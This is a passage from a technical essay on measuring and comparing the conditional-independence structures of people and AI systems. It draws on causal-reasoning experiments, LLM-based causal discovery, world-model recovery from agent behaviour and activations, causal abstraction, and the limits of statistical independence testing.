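The result also depends on the cutoff below which a gap counts as zero. If the cutoff were 10 points instead of 5, the students' 9 points of explaining away would count as zero, and the students could appear to treat the causes as independent given the effect. Averaging is also a problem because each person has their own ontology. An average gap above zero means that some students linked the causes, but it doesn't show how many.

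### A mistake or an extra variable

The students may simply have made a mistake caused by an associative bias, a tendency to expect the variables in a network to go together. Davis and Rehder explain this bias with the mutation sampler, which assumes that people estimate probabilities by imagining a few possible states of the system, starting from one where everything is present or everything is absent. With so few samples, the starting point has too much influence, and the variables seem to occur together more often than they should. A student who reasons like this has the same three variables as the AI, and perhaps the same graph, but computes the probabilities badly.

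Alternatively, the students may have assumed an unmentioned factor that promotes both causes. A student might think, for example, that economic development draws people to cities and also makes them less religious. Suppose this factor is present half the time, and each cause has a 65% chance when it is present and a 35% chance when it is absent. Then each cause has a 54.5% chance when the other is present and a 45.5% chance when the other is absent, a gap of 9 points. The student's probabilities would be coherent, and the causes would be independent given the level of development.

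That student has four variables, including the AI's three, so the student's ontology refines the AI's. If the students were just mistaken, neither ontology refines the other. Each list over the shared variables is the same in both cases, so checking whether one list contains the other isn't enough to show which ontology, if either, refines the other.

*A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) provides the best evidence for a bias. Rehder taught 112 students about a network in which X causes two intermediate variables, which both cause Z. The intermediate variables should be independent given X when Z is unknown. When every cause made its effect more likely, the students' answers differed by an average of 9.6 points. When one of the intermediate variables instead made Z less likely, the difference fell to 2.5 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

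The mutation sampler predicted this result. In the second version, no state of the system fits all four links, so people have no obvious state to imagine first. By contrast, an unmentioned cause of the two intermediate variables should make them equally correlated in both versions, since its effect on them does not depend on how either affects Z.

Rehder also describes an older finding that is less decisive. When a common cause promotes one effect and prevents another, people treat the two effects as negatively correlated. The mutation sampler predicts this, but an unmentioned factor that acts on both effects in the same direction as the stated cause would also produce it.

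The 2017 experiment also provides evidence that students weren't relying on shared causes they knew about from the real world. Rehder and Waldmann varied the direction of each variable, so different students learned opposite relationships. If students had been relying on a real link between urbanization and religion, reversing one of the variables should have weakened or reversed the dependence. Dettki and colleagues report that neither the story nor the direction of the variables had a significant effect. Students could still have assumed that the causes were connected in some unspecified way.

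People seem to allow for factors that the story leaves out. The main evidence comes from fitting a causal network to the answers. The network has a "leak", the probability that the effect occurs when neither stated cause is present. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* finds that people give more weight to the leak, and less to the stated causes, than most models do.

However, a leak can account for the students' weak explaining away but not for the link they saw between the causes. A leak is an extra cause of the effect, and explaining the Markov violations requires an extra cause of the causes. Suppose that in the fever example something unrelated to infection and heatstroke also gives 20% of patients a fever. A feverish patient without heatstroke now has only a 36% chance of infection, so explaining away falls from 90 points to 26. But infection and heatstroke are still independent, so MV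 is still zero.

I think the evidence favours a bias overall, but it is indirect.

 

A more direct test would be to ask students what else might make both causes more likely, then repeat the questions with that factor held fixed. If the gap disappeared, the factor would belong among that student's variables. The instructions also need careful wording. Dettki notes that the models' prompts did not specify whether to consider unmentioned causes. One prompt in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* states that both causes "can independently bring about" the effect, which leaves open whether they tend to occur together.

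### Asking about independence directly

In *Large Language Models for Constrained-Based Causal Discovery*, Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about independence. Their system, chatPC, adapts the PC algorithm, a standard method for inferring causal graphs. PC starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if it finds that the pair is independent given other variables. PC normally tests independence using data, but chatPC asks a language model instead. The prompt describes the field and the variables and tells the model to reason before it answers. The researchers collected ten answers to each question and, in the simplest version, took a majority vote.

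They scored these votes against reference graphs:

| Network | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer (5 variables) | 64% | 72% |
| Burglar alarm (5 variables) | 45% | 81% |
| Asia, on respiratory disease (8 variables) | 51% | 73% |
| Proteins in cells (11 variables) | 45% | 93% |

The 93% is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all the statements tested on the protein network are false and GPT-4 seems to have reached that score by rejecting every statement. Across all the networks, it answered "no" to more than 70% of the questions.

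An analyst comparing ontologies wants to know what the AI believes, even when it is wrong, so accuracy is also the wrong standard. For instance, GPT-4 linked smoking directly to breathlessness. The reference graph for lung cancer has no such link, though Cohrs and colleagues point out that medical research supports one.

Consistency matters more. By the symmetry rule, a ⟂ b | c and b ⟂ a | c are the same statement, so swapping a and b should never change the answer. GPT-3.5's answers matched in only 51% of cases, which makes its list close to useless. GPT-4's answers matched in 87% of cases. This is well above chance, since two unrelated sets of answers that were each 70% "no" would match 58% of the time, but the order of the variables still changed the answer for roughly one statement in eight.

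Asking the same question repeatedly can help distinguish a "no" from uncertainty. Cohrs and colleagues also tried a statistical test that requires a clear lead for "yes" or "no" and otherwise uses a default answer. With ten answers, a standard test of this kind needs at least nine to agree. An analyst comparing ontologies could drop the default and record the unclear cases as "no position".

### What newer models achieve

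GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models do much better on the small networks. In *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 has an error score of zero on both the lung cancer and Asia networks, and scores of about 18, 35 and 49 on three larger ones. But the small networks are well-known examples, and Li and Russo warn in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) that a model may have memorised published graphs, so they also test models on random graphs built from a database of causal relations.

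Several recent systems take the independences from data and ask a language model only about the direction of the arrows. Li and Russo ask five times, keep only unanimous answers, and let strong statistical evidence override those answers. Lyu, Turcan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors*, shuffle the order of the possible answers when they ask. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, recommends treating statements from language models as soft evidence rather than ground truth.

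This makes sense for researchers who want the true causal graph, but it doesn't help much with comparing ontologies. Once researchers correct a model's answers with data, the graph no longer represents the model's own beliefs. The same applies to *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026), which resolves disagreements between a model's graph and one estimated from data. An analyst comparing ontologies would want to keep the model's graph from before this step.

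*Step-by-Step Causality* (2026) is closer to what a comparison needs. For each pair of variables, its system asks a panel of language-model "experts" a fixed series of questions, including whether the two are conditionally independent and whether they have a hidden common cause. Also asking people about hidden common causes would help show whether they link two causes by mistake or because they assume an extra variable.

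### Finding the agent's own model

The collider experiments give the agent the graph. A language model that keeps the two causes independent may only be following that description, and might link urbanization and religion if it hadn't been told how they were related. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* describes most models as following the stated rules more strictly than people do. In the chatPC tests, GPT-4 did very well on the burglar alarm, where the prompt stated most of the connections. To find out what an agent believes, an analyst should describe the variables without the links. Asking again with a deliberately wrong graph would show how readily the agent adopts the graph it is given.

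Outside knowledge confounds an experiment about reasoning from a stated graph, but a comparison of ontologies is meant to measure it. Dettki and colleagues found signs of it in the four models they tested. The fitted strengths of the two causes differed by at least 0.45 for every model, compared with 0.12 for the average student, although the instructions gave no reason to treat the causes differently. Replacing the names with random strings removes most of this knowledge, so the resulting change in a model's answers roughly indicates how much the knowledge contributed.

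Models, like people, may also use outside knowledge to bring in variables that the analyst never listed. When Cohrs and colleagues asked GPT-4 about pairs of statistics that are correlated only by coincidence, it usually called them independent. But it linked American chicken consumption to oil imports, on the grounds that oil prices affect the cost of transporting chicken.

In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, adding unrelated sentences, which should not affect the answers, made Markov violations more common and weakened explaining away in many models. Step-by-step reasoning largely restored explaining away. The researchers had no human answers for these conditions, so we don't know whether people would be less affected.

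Asking a language model to reason before it answers can change which independences it lists. Dettki reports that some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, show explaining away only when they reason first, and that reasoning removes most Markov violations but makes others worse. The analyst may therefore get two different independence models from one AI system, and should record which instructions produced each.

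Finally, an agent's probabilities may be inconsistent with each other. The collider tasks include a simple check for this. When the effect is present, the probability of one cause must lie between its probability when the other cause is also present and its probability when the other cause is absent. If it doesn't, no probability distribution matches the answers, and any independences computed from them are suspect. But exact coherence is too strict a requirement. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models' conditional beliefs against four inequalities, and no model satisfied all four in more than 0.206% of cases on any topic. The test allowed almost no rounding error, so the result doesn't show how serious the violations were.

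Yes-or-no answers can also be inconsistent, but a check based on causal graphs may be too strict. Li and Russo give an example in which education and race both influence occupation. Tests on the data suggested that education and race were independent both overall and given occupation. Their program rejected the second statement, because a graph can satisfy both only if it leaves education or race unconnected to occupation. However, two coin flips and a written record of both results satisfy the same pair of statements, even though the record depends on each flip. The semigraphoid rules allow this combination, so they are the safer check on an agent's answers.

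## Recovering an AI system's independences from its behaviour and internals

An AI system may state that patients' recovery is independent of drug dose, conditional on age, but choose doses as if it weren't. Its answers and its decisions may depend on different models of the world. Researchers have therefore tried to infer a system's model from its choices, from the sequences it will continue, and from its activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output.

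### Choices under changed conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes must have learned a causal model of that environment. The agent makes one decision, and its payoff depends on that decision and on other variables. An experimenter intervenes on the variables, for instance by forcing one to take a certain value, and tells the agent about the change. If the agent has zero regret, meaning it loses no payoff compared with the best possible decision, under every such change and every random mixture of changes, its choices almost always determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that influence the payoff.

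The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's choice flips. Suppose a program bets on whether a simulated patient has a fever. As in the ward described earlier, 75% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected patients have one, and we assume infection causes the difference. The program should bet on a fever if the experimenter infects the patient, and against one if the experimenter suppresses any fever.

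The experimenter infects the patient with probability q and otherwise suppresses any fever, and tells the program only the value of q. The chance of a fever is 0.75q, so the program should change its bet when that chance reaches 50%, at q = 2/3. An analyst who sees only the bets can calculate from a change at 2/3 that the probability of fever after infection is 0.5 ÷ (2/3), or 75%. A similar random choice between preventing infection and forcing a fever gives the 10% probability for uninfected patients. The two probabilities differ, so infection affects fever.

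In Richens and Everitt's example, the payoff depends directly on both variables, so the same procedure can show whether forcing either variable changes the other. The analyst learns which way the arrow points, which a list of independences often can't show. The analyst can then read the independences off the finished graph using d-separation.

However, the analyst has to know the payoffs and supply the variables, so the procedure can't reveal that the program divides patients in a way that has no name in medicine. The agent also has to cope with changes to every relevant variable, and its decision must not affect the other variables that determine its payoff. That last condition excludes most problems in which an agent controls its surroundings, though *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), an overview, cites a later result that covers them.

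Real agents also make mistakes. When regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links can disappear from the graph. A missing link looks like an independence, so the list recovered from an agent that makes mistakes may include independences that don't hold in the agent's own model.

### Goals that take several steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that act repeatedly. The agent sees the whole state of its environment and receives goals, each a sequence of smaller goals. If it achieves these sequences nearly as often as the best possible agent, its choices reveal approximately how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

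The analyst finds these probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, suppose a robot must either press a left button and then see a sticky door open more than five times in ten pushes, or press a right button and see it open five times or fewer. The button it presses shows which outcome it treats as more likely. The analyst then changes the threshold. If the robot presses left when the threshold is five but right when it is six, it acts as if each push has roughly a 60% chance of opening the door.

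Longer goals give better estimates. If P is the true probability, n is the largest number of steps in a goal, and δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best agent, the error is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). With P at 50% and δ at 10%, this is about 11 percentage points for goals of 50 steps and 2 points for 1,000 steps. For an event with a 1% chance, the error can still be about 2 points with 50-step goals, so the analyst can't tell whether the agent treats the event as possible.

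The researchers tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. But the researchers proved that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results may carry no information about these probabilities.

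An analyst can use the recovered probabilities to test independences over time. If the chance that a push opens the door is the same whether a light is on or off, the door's next position is independent of the light given the door's current position and the push. But the probabilities generally don't show which way an arrow points between two variables at the same moment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

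Both theorems recover the true structure of the environment because they assume that the agent does well there. Richens and colleagues point out that their procedure instead recovers the agent's own model of the environment if we assume that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs. Likewise, in the betting example, a program that wrongly believed that 60% of infected patients have a fever would change its bet at q = 5/6 instead of 2/3.

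### Histories that lead to the same state

Many AI systems learn to predict sequences rather than to act. Kim (2026) notes in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* that such a system can learn which events go together without learning what would happen if someone acted differently. Its predictions still show how it groups past sequences into states. A state is a summary of the past that is sufficient for predicting the future, so the future is independent of the past given the state. For example, a taxi's route from here to its destination doesn't depend on how it got here.

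Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test whether a model's predictions are consistent with the true states. They consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The usual test, which checks whether the model's next prediction is legal, can be far too easy to pass. In one example, players drop discs into seven columns with room for 1,000 discs each. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it stores nothing about the board.

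The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether, given two histories that lead to different states, the model finds the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. These continuations can be many steps long.

The researchers applied both tests to taxi routes in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned the routes into lists of directions and trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. A state was the taxi's current intersection and its destination. All three models predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time.

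| Training routes | Compression score | Share of real differences found | Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 0.05 | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |

A model that fails the compression test divides the past too finely. Its predictions still depend on the taxi's earlier route after we fix the intersection and destination, even though the real map makes that route irrelevant. If a model fails the distinction test, it divides the past too coarsely, and its predictions are independent of a difference between two states that affects the future.

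The model trained on random walks mostly made the first kind of error, and it performed well with detours until they became very frequent. When 75% of turns were detours, it completed 74% of its routes. The other two models made both kinds of error, and detours on just 1% of turns reduced their share of valid routes to 69% and 52%. If a model made only the first kind of error, its states would refine those of the map, and if it made only the second kind, they would be coarser. Vafa and colleagues don't describe the errors in terms of refining and coarsening. Their tests could compare a model with a person's map just as easily as with the true one.

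The same tests can distinguish models that look alike on easier ones. Two models trained on the board game Othello both passed the next-move test, but the one trained on artificial games did well on both of these tests, while the one trained on championship games did badly. Among language models, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 for compression, because when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often allowed different further clues after each. These language models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

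### Beliefs and factors in the activations

An analyst also can't rely on the activations alone, because the right state can be readable from them even when the model doesn't use it as a state in its predictions. A simple formula fitted to the activations identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time in all three taxi models, including the two that failed both tests.

In some cases, theory predicts what the activations should contain. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from random processes with hidden states. The best possible predictor of such a sequence keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the sequence so far. For one process with three hidden states, these beliefs form a fractal when plotted. They fitted a linear map from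 the 64 numbers in the network's final layer to the beliefs, and the map's output showed the same fractal. As a check, they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, and the fractal disappeared.

A second process had 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol but differ about later ones. Distances between the network's activations matched distances between the belief states much better (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore represented differences between belief states that matter for predicting beyond the next symbol.

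The evidence from ordinary language is weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used a language model to write text while a hidden variable with eight values subtly influenced each word. A small transformer trained on the text tracked the variable, and the current value could be identified from its activations 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a pretrained language model, for similar patterns. Of 13 candidates, five helped predict the next word in the expected way, and interventions gave some support to only one of these.

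To find independences, the analyst also needs to know whether a network tracks several variables separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five hidden processes into one sequence. Each symbol encoded one output from every process, but the network received only an arbitrary number standing for that combination. Tracking the five processes separately takes 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 242. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and each process had its own two-dimensional subspace, roughly perpendicular to the others.

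Such separation is evidence of independence given the symbols so far. If two processes are independent in this sense, a network can store its beliefs about them separately without losing information. The processes can still depend on each other overall. In another experiment, each process influenced the ones after it, and the network still stored its beliefs about them separately. Separate subspaces for infection and age would therefore suggest that a program treats them as independent given a patient's record, but not that it treats them as independent across the whole ward.

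An analyst may also find an independence in a network's activations that does not hold in its training data. When the researchers replaced some symbols with random ones, the five processes were no longer independent given the sequence, because the network could not identify which symbols were random. The network still began by storing the processes separately, which took fewer dimensions but made its predictions worse, and it used more dimensions only later in training. With little noise, it stored them separately throughout training.

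In larger models the separation is less tidy. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, gave ten models texts that switched between English and German every three sentences and changed topic every four. They looked for two timers in the activations, one counting sentences since the last switch of language and the other counting sentences since the last change of topic. Removing the plane for the language timer eliminated 84% of the readable information about that timer but only 3% of the information about the topic timer. Yet the two planes met at an angle of about 54°, compared with 80° for unrelated planes, and each contained some information about the other timer. So two variables can be removed separately even when their subspaces are not perpendicular.

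The same experiment shows that a variable that can be read from a model's activations may not affect what the model does. When the researchers shifted the activations to change a timer, the value they read out changed to the intended one in 94% of cases. But they found that shifting the language timer had no consistent effect on how likely the model was to continue in English or German, beyond that of an equally large shift to the topic timer.

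### Testing a human concept by intervention

Causal abstraction starts with a human-level model and tests whether a network works the same way. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory. The analyst needs an alignment between the model and the network, which *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines as a division of the network's variables into separate blocks, one for each human-level variable, perhaps with some variables left over. A rule for each block turns its values into values of the corresponding human-level variable.

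Suppose a doctor thinks that symptoms indicate infection, and that infection and age determine whether a patient will get worse. An analyst suspects that certain directions in a program's activations represent infection. The analyst runs the program on an infected patient and an uninfected one, then copies the uninfected patient's values along those directions into the infected patient's run. If the suspicion is correct, the program should predict what the doctor would predict for an uninfected patient the same age as the infected one. The share of swaps for which the two predictions match is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

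The analyst can use similar interventions to test an independence. In the doctor's model, the prediction doesn't depend on fever once infection and age are known. To test whether the program shares this independence, the analyst can change the fever entry in a patient's record while holding the infection directions at their original values. If the prediction changes, fever affects it other than through the infection directions, and the program doesn't share the doctor's independence.

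### Maps that can match anything

This test depends on which maps the analyst allows between activations and human variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm perfectly if the maps are unrestricted. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A complicated enough map can then recover the input from the activations and calculate the human variable itself, so the analyst can find the variable even if the network doesn't compute it.

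They also demonstrated this in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with the right name. Using non-linear maps, they matched an algorithm for this task to untrained language models with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. They also matched it to small trained models that couldn't do the task.

Unrestricted maps would make comparing ontologies useless. An analyst could use them to find the doctor's variables, with all the doctor's independences, in almost any program, and would therefore judge almost every program's ontology equal to the doctor's.

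The theorem does not apply if the analyst allows only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the activations but not bend them. However, the analyst then misses any variable that the network stores in a curved form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small networks that store sequences of symbols this way, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model with a non-linear variable that affects its output. Linear maps may therefore miss little in language models, though the same paper reports that some neuroscientists consider even arbitrary linear maps too permissive.

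A stricter rule would give each human variable its own set of neurons. This would make the map easy to inspect, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so the rule would exclude many variables that a network uses.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) uses separate blocks, penalises maps that ignore real causal influences, and changes several variables at once to catch interactions that single changes would miss. The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of variables, and the paper acknowledges that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass.

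Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed. As another check, an analyst could therefore fit the same kind of map to the trained program and to an untrained copy, and count only the accuracy that the trained one adds. But there is no principled rule for how complicated the map may be. With too flexible a map, the analyst will find a concept of infection in a program that has none, and with too rigid a map, the analyst may miss a concept that the program stores in an unexpected form.

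## Telling real differences from errors of measurement

No method of measuring an agent's independences can show that two variables are exactly independent. People's ratings vary, language models change their answers when an analyst swaps the variables in a question, and every sample is finite. So the analyst chooses a tolerance and accepts an independence if the measured dependence is below it. This can make two agents who agree about everything appear to disagree.

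### Measuring dependence in bits

The usual measure is conditional mutual information, which we used earlier to show that independence models form a lattice. It is the amount by which learning b reduces uncertainty about a when c is already known, I(a; b | c) = H(a | c) − H(a | b, c). We measure it in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

By the chain rule, I(a; b, c) = I(a; b) + I(a; c | b). Together, b and c give as much information about a as b gives alone, plus what c adds once we know b. Taking c first gives the same total.

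Suppose the tolerance is 0.02 bits, and half of all patients receive a high dose and half a low dose. If 58% of one group and 42% of the other recover, dose and recovery share just under 0.02 bits, so the analyst would call them independent. A gap of 9 points around 50%, similar to the students' in the collider experiment, is only about 0.006 bits. Rare outcomes are more worrying. If the high dose killed 3% of patients and the low dose killed none, dose and death would share only 0.015 bits, which is also below the tolerance. No single tolerance suits every variable, because the measure doesn't depend on how much an outcome matters.

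### A conflict between agents who agree

Here are invented figures for 1,000 patients:

| Patients | High dose | Of these, recovered | Low dose | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 286 | 230 (80%) | 214 | 145 (68%) |
| Older | 214 | 69 (32%) | 286 | 56 (20%) |
| All | 500 | 299 (60%) | 500 | 201 (40%) |

Each of the six elementary statements has its own amount of dependence:

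| Statement | Dependence in bits |
|---|---|
| dose ⟂ age given recovery | 0.002 |
| dose ⟂ age | 0.015 |
| dose ⟂ recovery given age | 0.015 |
| dose ⟂ recovery | 0.028 |
| age ⟂ recovery given dose | 0.176 |
| age ⟂ recovery | 0.189 |

With a cut-off of 0.02 bits, the analyst accepts dose ⟂ age (0.015 bits) and dose ⟂ recovery | age (0.015 bits) but rejects dose ⟂ recovery (0.028 bits). The third statement follows from the first two by the semigraphoid rules, so the resulting list isn't an independence model and has no place in the lattice. This can happen because the two small dependences add up. By the chain rule, age and recovery together share 0.015 + 0.015 = 0.030 bits with dose, and recovery alone can account for almost all of this.

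Suppose a doctor and an AI system both believe these figures. The analyst asks the doctor how dose relates to age and to recovery, but asks the AI only how dose relates to recovery among patients of the same age. The doctor accepts dose ⟂ age and denies dose ⟂ recovery, and the AI accepts dose ⟂ recovery | age. The same answers led to the verdict "in conflict" earlier, but here the doctor and the AI agree on every number.

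### Repairing the list

The analyst could close the list under the rules by adding dose ⟂ recovery. The list would then be a valid model, but dose would be irrelevant to recovery in that model even though the recovery rates differ by 20 points.

We can at least bound the error that closing a list introduces. Kenig (2023), in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models*, turns each semigraphoid rule into an inequality between amounts of information. For a Bayesian network, the error in any independence read off the graph is at most the sum of the errors in the statements used to build it, a result that first appeared in *Approximate Implication with d-Separation* (2021). A network of ten variables needs at most nine of these statements, so if we tolerate an error of 0.02 bits in each, we could miss a dependence of 0.18 bits between variables the graph treats as independent,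 which is nearly the difference between a 75% and a 25% recovery rate.

An analyst can also repeat the comparison with a range of tolerances. With a tolerance between 0.002 and 0.015 bits, the list for this ward contains only dose ⟂ age | recovery. Between 0.028 and 0.176, it contains all four statements that make up dose ⟂ (age, recovery). Both lists are valid models, and the contradiction appears only between 0.015 and 0.028. An analyst should trust a verdict more if it holds over a wide range, but the range doesn't show whether the dose matters.

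I think keeping the numbers is better. Numbers calculated from a single distribution obey the chain rule, so they can't contradict each other. For two agents, the analyst can treat each accepted independence as an upper limit on a dependence, and each denial as a lower limit. Suppose the doctor puts the dependence between dose and recovery at 0.028 bits or more. If the limits for dose ⟂ age and dose ⟂ recovery | age are 0.005 bits each, the conflict is real, because they add up to only 0.010. If the limits are 0.015 each, they add up to 0.030, and both agents could be right. This test is part of the proposal, but it follows from the chain rule.

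It works for other rules only if small errors in the accepted statements guarantee a small error in the conclusion. This holds for Studený's four-variable rule, because the earlier argument for it also shows that the error in its conclusion is at most the sum of the other three errors. *Integrity Constraints Revisited* (Kenig and Suciu, 2018) proves that for any implication derived from the basic inequalities of information theory, the error grows by at most a fixed factor. Its general limit on that factor is about 21 trillion for four variables, although Kenig and Suciu have shown only that the factor must be at least 3.

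Some valid implications have no such limit. Kenig and Suciu give an example in which c ⟂ d | a, c ⟂ d | b, a ⟂ b and b ⟂ c | d together imply c ⟂ d. The first three conditions hold exactly in one family of distributions. In one member of that family, b and c share 0.0003 bits given d, while c and d share 0.0098 bits, about 34 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as both numbers shrink, so lowering the tolerance doesn't remove the problem. An analyst should be wary of any conflict that depends on such an implication.

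Kenig proves that the fifth rule, which gave a false alarm earlier with Celsius and Fahrenheit, has no limit either. Suppose two thermometers each show "fever" or "no fever" and disagree for one patient in a thousand. Once we know one reading, the other adds at most 0.011 bits about infection, so both of the rule's starting statements pass at a tolerance of 0.02 bits. The rule then implies that infection is unrelated to either reading, although infection and fever shared 0.34 bits of information in the ward example at the start. The rule can fail this way even when every combination of readings is possible, which is the condition that makes it valid for exact independences.

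### Why no test works for every distribution

All this assumes that the analyst knows the amounts of dependence. If the analyst has to estimate them from a sample, no useful test of conditional independence works for all continuous distributions, as Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*.

Their theorem covers numerical variables X, Y and Z with a joint probability density, and independently drawn samples of any size. If a test wrongly reports a dependence at most 5% of the time for every such distribution in which X ⟂ Y | Z holds, then it also reports a dependence at most 5% of the time for every such distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z. The test therefore does no better than ignoring the data and reporting a dependence at random 5% of the time. The same is true for any other error rate, for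 tests that use random numbers, and for variables confined to a fixed range.

A continuous variable can hide information in its endless decimal places. Suppose dose and recovery are dependent at every age. Someone could change the recorded ages by far less than a thousandth of a second so that the last digits encode the dose. The exact altered age would then reveal the dose, so recovery could add no information about it, and the two would be independent given the altered age. No test can check for all of the endless possible codes.

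Shah and Peters note that only Z needs to be continuous. If age has two values, "younger" and "older", the analyst can test for independence within each group. Sutherland's *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (2026) proves that good tests exist whenever Z has a finite or countable set of values. But grouping ages can create a dependence. If doctors give the oldest patients less of the drug, and these patients also recover less often, then dose and recovery can be dependent among "older" patients even if they are independent at each exact age.

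Sutherland also considers tests that control false alarms only in the long run, separately for each distribution, but even these can't be relied on to detect every dependence. If the analyst fixes a threshold on a suitable measure of dependence, however, some test will almost always detect any dependence above it, given enough data. This supports using a tolerance, since the analyst can test whether a dependence is large enough to matter but can't, in general, test whether it is exactly zero.

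Otherwise the analyst needs assumptions. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) lists several that make testing possible. Two examples are that the distribution of X given Z changes smoothly with Z, and that the analyst knows that distribution. Knowing the distribution is realistic for an AI system, because the analyst can write the test cases and decide how dose varies with age. It is less realistic for hospital records.

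*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) studies a widely used test and traces its false alarms mainly to errors in estimating how the other variables depend on Z. If the test adjusts badly for age, for instance, an effect of age may look like an effect of the dose. Hidden decimal places, then, probably aren't what makes tests fail in practice. The paper also finds that the settings that help the test detect real dependences tend to cause more false alarms.

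### Learning many statements from fewer questions

Each test can go wrong, and a comparison may need many tests. With n variables there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and for each pair there are 2^(n−2) sets of other variables that might be known. This gives 24 elementary statements for four variables, 11,520 for ten and about 50 million for twenty. If ten variables were all independent, testing every statement with a 5% error rate would produce 576 false dependences on average.

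Amini, Aragam and Zhou (2026), in *Learning general conditional independence structures via the neighbourhood lattice*, store the same information more compactly. For each variable and each set of other variables, they find the smallest subset that makes the rest of the set irrelevant to that variable. This subset is called the set's Markov boundary. Many sets have the same boundary, and the sets that share a boundary m are exactly those that contain m and are contained in some largest set M, so storing m and M is enough.

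Suppose exposure causes infection, which causes both fever and cough. For fever, any set that includes infection has infection alone as its boundary, because once infection is known, exposure and cough add no information about fever. Four sets include infection, from {infection} up to {infection, exposure, cough}. Storing only the smallest and largest of these sets is enough to record all four independences that involve fever, such as fever ⟂ cough | (infection, exposure).

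The savings grow with the number of variables. In an example with 15 variables, the 16,384 sets for one variable fall into 319 families. The researchers' program found these families with 2,208 questions and could then read off all 62,592 independences involving that variable. An analyst could put that many questions to a language model, but it would be impractical to put them to a doctor. The count assumes that every answer is correct.

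The method requires the fifth rule and also composition, which says that a ⟂ b | c and a ⟂ d | c together imply a ⟂ (b, d) | c. Two fair coins break composition, because whether they match is independent of each coin but not of both together. Of the 22 models over three variables, 8 break at least one of these two rules. The method covers every model that a Bayesian network can represent exactly and some that no graph can. If an agent's model is not among these, the stored families may give the wrong independences.

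To learn from data, Amini and colleagues use a measure that Shah and Peters proposed. It predicts each of two variables from the known ones and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. This can miss a real dependence, for instance if patients recover best on a medium dose. Their guarantee therefore assumes that the correlation is at least some value α whenever the two variables really are dependent. It also assumes that the boundaries are small and the predictions vary smoothly. Under these conditions, adding variables only slightly increases the amount of data needed, but halving α requires at least four times as much.

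The assumption about α removes the problem with tolerances by ruling out dependences too weak to classify. That assumption might be reasonable for a simulated system, but I see no reason to expect it to hold for a doctor's beliefs.

### How far apart two models are

Since single statements are unreliable, an analyst may prefer to measure how much two models differ overall. The simplest way is to count the statements on which they disagree, as Wahl and Runge do for causal graphs. They calculate the share of disagreements separately for each possible number of known variables, then average those shares. For large graphs, they suggest checking a random sample of statements.

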